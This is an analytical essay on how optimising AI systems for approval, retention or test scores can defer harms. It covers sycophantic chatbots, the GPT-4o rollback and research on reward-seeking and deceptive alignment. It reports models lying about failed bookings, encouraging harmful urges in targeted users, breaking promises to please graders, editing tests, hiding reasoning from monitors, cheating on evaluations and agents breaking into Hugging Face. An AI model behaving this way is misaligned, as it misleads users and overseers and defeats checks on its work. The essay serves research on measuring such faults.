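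Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm to their users. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed features such as infinite scroll to be addictive. The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The American Conservative's *Meta and YouTube at Fault for Social Media Addiction, Jury Finds* reports that the jury assigned 70% of the blame to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Testimony suggested that Meta had prioritized young users because they were more likely to stay for years.

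Both companies dispute the verdict, and Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). ABC News reported in July that Meta had appealed (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and a few days later that YouTube had too (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

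The verdict concerns one person, so it is poor evidence of how much harm these platforms do on average. Also, designers choose features such as infinite scroll, whereas a recommender learns from clicks. But hundreds of similar cases are pending in American courts, and together they could cost the companies far more than $6 million.

Liability still corrects harm very slowly. About 14 years passed between Kaley's first use of YouTube and the verdict, and no company can wait that long before deciding whether to launch a ranking. The threat of a lawsuit can improve a recommender sooner only if people at the company predict the harm and weigh it against the extra use the ranking would bring.

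## Chatbots tuned on approval and return visits

A recommender has to infer what people thought of a video from clicks and viewing time, but a chatbot's developer can ask them, and many put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Users usually give a thumbs-up to a correct and useful answer, but they may also give one to an answer that tells them what they want to hear. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much.

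A chatbot can be sycophantic without agreeing with a false statement. Suppose someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the statement but still gives the person the reassurance they wanted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this *social sycophancy*. It is hard to detect because a personal quarrel has no reference answer to compare the reply with.

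### How ratings reach the model

User ratings can affect a chatbot both in training and when the company decides whether to release a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both steps for ChatGPT. In training, several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

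Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version. It compares the versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and "usage patterns".

However long an A/B test runs, it mostly collects people's first reactions to answers. The ratings used in training record the same kind of reaction, so the test is a weak check on the training. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval will favour that model.

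### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such a failure in simulation before any company reported one. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and rate its answers. They then trained Llama on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

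In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. The false claim harms the user after they have rated the conversation, when they discover that they have no ticket.

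In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging the urge, it learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model. Averaging over all users would also make the harm look fifty times smaller than it was for the 2%.

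Two safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking.

Williams and colleagues built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their four scenarios unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence of what a model can learn from such ratings but not of how often real people give them.

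Training on real reactions has had milder effects in at least one case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to get "love" reactions said "bye!" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tended to give that reaction at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes for no reason. This reward hacking made chats shorter, so training for approval doesn't necessarily keep people talking.

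### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o was a more serious case. The company finished releasing it in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no weights or measurements that would let outsiders test it.

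Changes that are harmless separately can together make a chatbot favour flattery, as a calculation with invented scores shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If one change moves a quarter of the total weight from the primary signal to the others, the frank answer still wins by 0.725 to 0.65. If a second change moves another quarter, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A developer who tested each change alone would miss the problem, because the frank answer would win both tests.

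Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable figures and released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

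By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse or reinforced negative emotions. These faults were visible in the answers themselves, so they were not costs that appeared only later. A test for sycophancy could have caught them before the release, much as better tests would catch many of the faults in agents' code.

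OpenAI also worried about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Such effects may take weeks or months to develop, as may the end of a friendship after a chatbot has encouraged somebody's grudge. The update was in use too briefly for anyone to measure these effects. A milder version might have passed the same checks and stayed in use long enough to cause them, because its responses would not have looked absurd in the first weekend.

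OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B test looked good. These measures deal with faults that people can see at once. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain in either account how it would measure this, and the changes listed in the second include no measurement taken weeks or months after a conversation.

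### Flattering answers and unrepaired quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic answers affect people who are in a conflict. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. When users made general requests for advice, the models approved far more often than people, who did so in 39% of cases. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and they approved of harmful acts, such as forging a signature, in 47% of cases.

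The paper's best-known figure, that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans, seems to be the average of three percentage-point differences (48, 51 and 47). Readers could easily mistake it for a ratio. The models tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so newer models may behave differently.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared a sycophantic answer with one that disapproved of the user's behaviour. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the forum. The first also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The table gives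 the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the answer | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, apparent author varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

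People preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologize or put things right. When the conflicts were their own, the effect on willingness to make repairs was smaller but still clear, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to −0.22. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received the disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that an AI had written the answer made a significant difference to these judgements.

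The experiments had no neutral answer for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. They therefore show only the difference between the effects of approving and disapproving answers, and some of that difference may come from disapproving answers making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately chose ambiguous, fairly minor disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

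Cheng and colleagues measured everything right after the conversation, and nobody followed the participants to see whether fewer apologies led to more broken friendships. Asking participants again later might not reveal this harm. Hindsight ratings helped in the shopping experiments because a shopper eventually learns whether the television has 8K, but someone who never apologizes doesn't learn how the friend would have responded. Part of the harm also falls on the friend, who never rates the chatbot.

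### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*. The chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. The user could let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. The user could also hand over personal decisions and actions, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it. The researchers measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does afterwards.

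Another Claude model graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones.

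Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it is not just a result of people rating personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

When there were signs that harm had already happened, users who had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values gave fewer thumbs-ups than average. This is partly a result of the selection method, because the researchers often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Most of them seemed to go on believing it, so they had no reason to complain. Users can report a harm through a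 rating only after they notice it, and by then many will have no reason to return to the old conversation and change their rating.

These findings don't show that misleading answers caused the higher ratings. The same users might have given as many thumbs-ups to equally warm answers that challenged them more, but Sharma and colleagues had no such answers to compare. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

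A further test suggests that training on people's preferences does not always make these patterns worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each. They then selected the best answer using a *preference model*, a reward model trained on choices between answers. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the selected answer was disempowering. A carefully trained preference model may therefore be safer than raw thumbs-up ratings, but this one would not have removed the problem. The grading was noisy, and the result covers one company's model on artificial prompts.

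The share of rated conversations with these problems rose during 2025, especially after May. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, different people had started giving ratings, or users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

### A four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial of daily chatbot use, whose effects can't be seen in single conversations. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial with 981 people, who each had to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice, making nine groups.

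The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, people using either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those using text on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 5% of the spread in loneliness among participants at the start. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned to personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

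Adjusting for time spent makes the engaging voice's effects hard to judge. People used it for 6.16 minutes a day, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes for text. If the voice harms people by getting them to talk longer, comparing people with equal talking time leaves out that harm.

People who talked longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people, even after accounting for how they started. But they chose how long to talk, so someone going through a bad month might both talk more and become lonelier without either causing the other. The advantages of the voices were also smaller among heavy users than light users. This doesn't show that the benefits wore off, because it doesn't compare early weeks with late ones.

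Loneliness fell very slightly across all the groups over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could be due to the season or the holidays. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants received $100 for completing the study. Most talked for little more than the required time, and the average was 5.3 minutes a day. The trial suggests that a few minutes of daily conversation does most adults little harm within a month, but it can't show much about people who choose to talk for hours.

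Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 randomized trials of sustained chatbot use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit for well-being.

### Time spent, approval and return visits

AI companies respond that they don't try to maximize the time people spend with their chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people do what they came to do. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic likewise asks the model not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance.

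OpenAI's published account of its training, though limited, is consistent with this reply, since the reward signals it listed in May 2025 do not include time spent. But the list does include "do users like them", and the company's A/B tests look at "usage patterns", a term it did not define. In its August statement, OpenAI added that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A company can therefore truthfully deny that it maximizes time spent while still favouring versions that people approve of and return to. Anthropic's preference model also fell short of the company's aim in the test by Sharma and colleagues, since it did not reliably choose answers that left users in charge.

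Return visits can reflect harms that users discover only after they have rated a chatbot. Someone whose chatbot invented a flight booking may give it a thumbs-up that evening, then learn at the airport that the booking doesn't exist and never use the chatbot again. Retention is therefore a better measure than immediate approval when users discover the harm, blame the chatbot for it and have an alternative.

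Good personal advice can reduce return visits to a chatbot. Suppose people consult one weekly about a quarrel until it ends. After each visit, frank advice has a 50% chance of ending the quarrel and flattering advice has a 25% chance (invented figures). People then make an average of 1/0.5 = 2 visits with frank advice and 1/0.25 = 4 with flattering advice, because the quarrel lasts twice as long.

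Some people with an unresolved quarrel would give up on the flattering chatbot. If a fraction d of them does so after each visit, the average number of visits becomes

1/(1 − 0.75(1 − d)).

This equals 2 when d is one-third. Return visits would therefore expose the worse advice only if more than a third of the people it had failed gave up on it each week. Few would give up if they enjoyed the conversations and blamed the other person.

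The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a realistic worry. Sycophantic answers raised both the rated quality and people's stated likelihood of returning, so a company using either measure would have picked the sycophantic chatbot. People who say they will return may not do so, and they might tire of constant praise after a few weeks. A longer A/B test could check this, but it would still count people who had become unable to make decisions without the chatbot among its most loyal users.

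For this kind of advice, retention therefore mostly measures engagement over a longer period. A company could instead ask a random sample of users some months later whether they had settled the quarrel or still saw their friends, and compare the answers between versions of the chatbot. This would cost more than counting visits and would miss harms that users hadn't noticed, but it wouldn't reward the chatbot just for being used.

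### Laws on companion chatbots

Some American states regulate *companion chatbots*, which offer friendship or emotional support. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report stating how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue.

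Over several years, the reports will create a record of how many referrals were made, but not of what happened to the people referred. A rise could mean that more users are in crisis or that the operator has become better at noticing them. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. It doesn't require operators to report what happens to users later. A company could meet its reporting duties under either law without finding out whether its regular users had become lonelier or lost touch with their friends.

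## Whether the system foresees the later cost

A chatbot can talk someone out of apologizing without expecting the friendship to end, and a coding agent can hard-code the year 2026 into a billing program without expecting errors the following January. This kind of unforeseeing deferral could account for all the late costs of AI systems described so far. Strategic deferral, in which the system predicts the cost and acts on that prediction, would produce the same advice and edits.

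### What each kind requires

A system can defer costs without foreseeing them if its actions vary and its score favours some actions whose costs come late. Training then makes those actions more common, whatever the system knows. Rogero describes a comparable shortcut in models trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models learned to recognize scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, which raised their scores, but they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. An image classifier has no information about later tests, so it can't have planned this.

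For strategic deferral, the system must know roughly when the evaluation ends, predict the later cost, and have a goal that a high score serves. That goal may be the score itself or something the score helps secure, such as release to customers. The billing agent would have to realize that the tests run in March, expect the hard-coded year to fail in January, and care more about passing than about next year's invoices. Some managers make a similar choice when they knowingly cut research to meet a profit target.

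The prediction must also affect the choice. Many coding agents could probably explain, if asked, why a hard-coded year will fail. But an agent that knows this may still hard-code the year out of habit, without using that knowledge.

A system can learn to predict later effects even when it is evaluated over a short period. People who rate a business plan on the day they read it will try to judge whether the business would succeed, so a model trained on their ratings scores higher if it can predict that too.

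Whether training also favours acting on such predictions depends on the mix of windows. Suppose, as before, that the typed-in year passes 95 March tests out of 100 and the sound repair passes 90. Now suppose developers postpone half the tests until January, when the typed-in year always fails and the sound repair still passes 90 times out of 100. The average pass rates, all from invented figures, are:

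| Policy | All tests in March | Half in March, half in January |
|---|---|---|
| Always type in the year | 95% | 47.5% |
| Always read the clock | 90% | 90% |
| Type in the year only if the test is in March | 95% | 92.5% |

When every test is in March, the simple habit scores as well as the policy that tracks dates, and it takes less reasoning, so training does not favour foresight. When the evaluation windows differ and the system can tell which one it faces, the policy that tracks them scores highest. Strategic deferral is therefore more likely when some evaluations run longer than others and the system can tell them apart.

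### Tests that could separate them

Four tests could help to distinguish the two kinds of deferral:

| Test | If the deferral is unforeseeing | If it is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Announce different windows, with no further training | Costs appear when they did before | Costs move to just after each announced closing date |
| Say truthfully that nobody will score the work | The habit continues | The shortcut loses its purpose and should become rarer |
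| Ask the system to forecast the cost of its own action | It may or may not know, and its choice doesn't depend on the answer | It can forecast the cost, if it answers honestly |
| Read its written reasoning | No plan that depends on when scoring ends | Possibly such a plan |

The most direct experiment is to tell different copies of the agent that their tests cover different periods. Suppose the billing program needs a list of public holidays, and the agent decides how many months the list covers. The developers tell some copies that the tests cover the next three months, and tell others six or twelve. If the lists run out after about three, six and twelve months, the agent is responding to what it was told. If it were acting out of habit, the lists would be the same length each time. The experiment would not need many runs, because with 300 for each announced period, the difference between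 two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

An honest agent might also respond, however, by taking the announcement as a hint about how long the company needs the list. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, met a similar problem. Their group, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. When they taught a model that one authority preferred a certain coding style, the model tended to infer that other authorities preferred it too. They therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences and measured

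gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f),

where R is how often the model does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The same contrast could be applied to the holiday list. Some copies of the agent would learn that the customer needs five years of holidays and the tests cover three months, and other copies would learn that the customer needs three months and the tests cover five years. An agent trying to meet the customer's needs would write the longer list in the first case, while an agent trying to score well would write it in the second.

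A capable model may also suspect that it is being tested. In some transcripts that Højmark and colleagues published, models recognized a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted to see. So the researchers trained copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the preferences as fact, instead of stating them in the prompt. Developers could change a model's beliefs about when grading stops in the same way. But Højmark and colleagues varied only what the grader preferred, and METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't vary when grading stopped either. The best available evidence on models and their graders therefore lacks the most direct test of strategic deferral.

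Removing the evaluation is easier but less informative. If an agent stops typing in years once it believes that nobody will score the work, it was probably doing so for the score. If it continues, it may be following a habit, or it may not believe that the work will go unscored. It may also type in the years because that is quick and it has no reason to do better work when nobody is scoring.

A forecast shows what a system can predict but not whether it uses the prediction. Liang and colleagues ran only a partial version of this test, because they asked their shopping chatbots about the products and not the outcome. A wrong forecast could also come from ignorance or from concealment. It may be more useful to ask for the forecast before the agent starts work. If the agent predicts that a hard-coded year will fail in January and then writes code that reads the year from the system clock, it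 had not considered the matter before, and one extra question fixes the problem. If it predicts the failure and hard-codes the year anyway, better foresight won't help, though habit could still be the explanation.

### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence than it was

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model wrote that January doesn't matter because the tests finish today, that would be strong evidence of strategic deferral. Models' written reasoning often describes other shortcuts this explicitly. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale.

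But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model for reward-seeking. The models reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

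Developers can make the problem worse by penalizing suspicious reasoning during training. According to Rogero, this can lead models to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating. Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo's finding that statements about being tested were far less common from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. Sol may be worse at recognizing tests, or it may recognize them without mentioning it, and the transcripts alone don't show which. A written plan to defer a cost would still be convincing evidence that a model foresaw it, but the absence of a plan is now only weak evidence that it didn't.

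### Learners that count only the present step

An early experiment with much simpler systems shows how easily behaviour can look like foresight. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a learner that counts only its present reward would still act on later effects. At each step, their learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the one before:

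| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so in the notation used earlier, E is +0.5 and L is −1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

Ordinary learners that counted only the present step almost always ended up defecting. This is a pure case of deferring a cost without foreseeing it, because the whole policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting and cannot contain a prediction.

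Krueger and colleagues counted this as passing the test because they wanted learners to ignore later effects. A recommender that ignores them has no incentive to change people's interests to make their clicks easier to predict. But ignoring later effects also keeps a learner from avoiding later costs, so a developer who makes a system short-sighted for safety should expect more later costs that the system did not foresee.

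When the researchers added *population-based training*, many populations of learners began to cooperate, although each learner still counted only its present reward. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperators earn more over time, so the copying step favoured them. In a variant where this outer process maximized the total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

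The learners' behaviour therefore followed the length of the selection window, although nobody told them about it and they could not have represented it. So if developers lengthen the window and retrain a system, late costs may well move or disappear even if the system has no foresight. A test for strategic deferral must change what the system believes about the window without changing its training.

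Cooperation sometimes emerged even without a longer window. In three of five runs, a learner that kept a running estimate of each action's immediate reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Learners tend to repeat their actions, so a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated just before and starts from the better row of the table. The method then wrongly attributes to the present action a benefit that came from the previous one.

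In the simple tests, Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the later results of one learner's actions fell on another. This did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

Companies run a similar outer process when they keep the chatbot version that retains the most users. This selection could produce a chatbot that encourages return visits without predicting that users will return.

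### Whether training favours aiming at the score

Unlike Krueger's learners, current language models can reason about how people will judge their work. In 2022 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that training a capable model on human ratings across many tasks would push it to use this ability. A model that understands it is in training can raise its score by working out what raters like. Raters make mistakes, such as preferring answers that confirm their opinions or missing a flaw that the model has covered up. A model that aims for high ratings can exploit these mistakes. Cotra thought this would give it a small advantage, in nearly every complex task, over a model that simply tries to help.

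Cotra's claim is about a model's behaviour, whatever its ultimate motives. A model might value high ratings for their own sake or seek them because they protect some other goal. In both cases it would do what she called "playing the training game".

Critics replied that a reward strengthens whatever reasoning came before it, but doesn't necessarily make the reward a goal. Neuroscientists know that stimulating certain brain areas is intensely rewarding, yet they don't do it to themselves. A model that had already learned good habits would also earn nearly the maximum reward, so training would put little pressure on it to think about ratings. Since people dislike being harmed or deceived, a model might learn not to harm or deceive them long before it learned to exploit raters.

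The pressure on models to aim at ratings depends largely on how often ratings differ from what people really want. If they rarely differ, the critics are probably right that the pressure is weak. Delayed harms make such differences more common, because ratings miss every harm that appears after they are given. But this does not show that models will aim at ratings, since a habit that involves no foresight can also be rated highly when its harms appear later.

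A more dangerous possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with goals of its own cooperates during training so that it can pursue those goals once oversight ends. In 2023 David Wheaton argued that the chance of this arising by default in transformative AI is less than 1%. Deceptive alignment requires a model to have goals, care about what happens long after the current training episode, understand what its developers want, and know that it is in training. Wheaton's argument depends mainly on the order in which these develop.

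Models first learn from huge amounts of text, which teaches them roughly what people mean by being helpful or ethical before they have any long-term goals. Later training changes a model in small steps, each of which improves its performance on the current examples. Training can then more easily point the model at a concept it already has than build a separate goal. A slightly longer-term goal would distract the model from the task without bringing any benefit, until the goal was long-term enough to make deception worthwhile. Wheaton thought that if developers rewarded events in a later episode, they would in effect just make the current episode longer.

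This is a reasonable argument against long-range plotting, but it barely addresses simpler forms of strategic deferral. Wheaton explicitly set aside models that aim directly at reward. Such a model doesn't need a plan for January if it is indifferent to anything that happens after the score is final, and a short training episode doesn't prevent that indifference.

Wheaton's argument also relies on training examples in which a model with the wrong goal scores worse than one with the right goal, so that training can correct it. He found it hard to imagine a wrong goal that would do well on every example in a varied set. The goal of producing work that holds up until the evaluation ends may be one, because costs that appear later never affect the score.

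### Evidence that models reason about graders

Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether models aim at their scores. They studied saved versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish a coding job. The researchers trained some copies to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others to believe the reverse. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

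| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the invented documents as after, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. In some transcripts, the model noted that leadership objected to broken promises, then broke one because it expected the grader to run the tests.

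The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence on the model increased during training, while the model's choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2 for its original version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

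These results come from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and models without the safety training that companies apply before release. Training on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers didn't intend. When they tested the method on models deliberately trained to please a known authority, it identified that authority in most but not all cases. The results are good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but they don't establish how common it is in released models.

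In its June evaluation, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its summary, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

A month later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Cotra and another METR staff member spent six days at OpenAI with Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood, studying what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the same title that the agents quickly found a way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept the results. Both investigations also reported attempts by models to hide misconduct.

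### From attention to deferral

The models in all these cases considered what the grader would accept, but none deferred a cost, because any harm they did was unrelated to when grading stopped. The broken promise is visible in the transcript as soon as the model uses the tool, and the choice of quotation marks harms nobody. The break-in at Hugging Face did its damage while the test was still running.

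A model may also be reward-seeking without foreseeing the later cost. For example, an agent might hardcode the current year because it expects the tests to pass, without considering that the code will break in January. But a reward-seeking model may write durable code if it believes the grader checks for durability.

Of the three conditions for strategic deferral, having a goal that the score serves has the strongest evidence, at least in some models during training. Knowing when evaluation ends is plausible, because an agent that recognizes a set of automated tests can infer that its score depends on how they run today. Predicting the later cost has the weakest evidence. Coding agents can probably foresee many simple failures, but none of the experiments by Højmark and colleagues involved a cost that arrived after scoring, so they could not show whether a model uses such a prediction to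 decide what it can get away with.

Developers running such a test would also need to announce the right evaluation window. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might want a high reward for the current episode, strong reinforcement of each separate action, or simply to be deployed. The evaluation ends at a different time for each of these goals. An agent that wants a high score on the billing task can ignore anything that happens after the March tests, but one that wants to stay deployed has to consider January too if its developers might trace the fault back to it. If developers told the second agent only the date when the task's score becomes final, it might not change its behavior, and they could wrongly conclude that it was not acting strategically.

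When an AI system's work fails late, the better default explanation for now is that the system did not foresee the later cost. This explanation requires less of the system, and in many tasks foreseeing the cost would not raise its score. The default could change as models get better at predicting consequences and at recognizing how developers evaluate them.

### Why the difference matters for measurement

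If the system doesn't foresee the later cost, better measurement works. Developers can set the clock forward to 2027, see the typed-in year fail, and retrain the agent. The agent doesn't adjust to the new test before that retraining, so the first result fairly shows how often the fault occurs, and developers can fairly compare it with results from older versions of the agent.

If an agent delays failures strategically, a test for those failures may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. An agent that learns that the tests now run to January 2027 may write a program that fails in February. The January result would look excellent, and the developers could not tell whether the agent had improved or had only delayed the failure. To interpret the score, they would first have to find out what the agent believed about the test.

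METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on detecting cheating. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's ability. Any undetected cheating would have raised the first figure, and costs that a model deliberately delayed until after the evaluation would be even harder to detect.

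METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This concern does not apply to a system that cannot foresee the later cost, so fewer late faults in a longer test would be good news.

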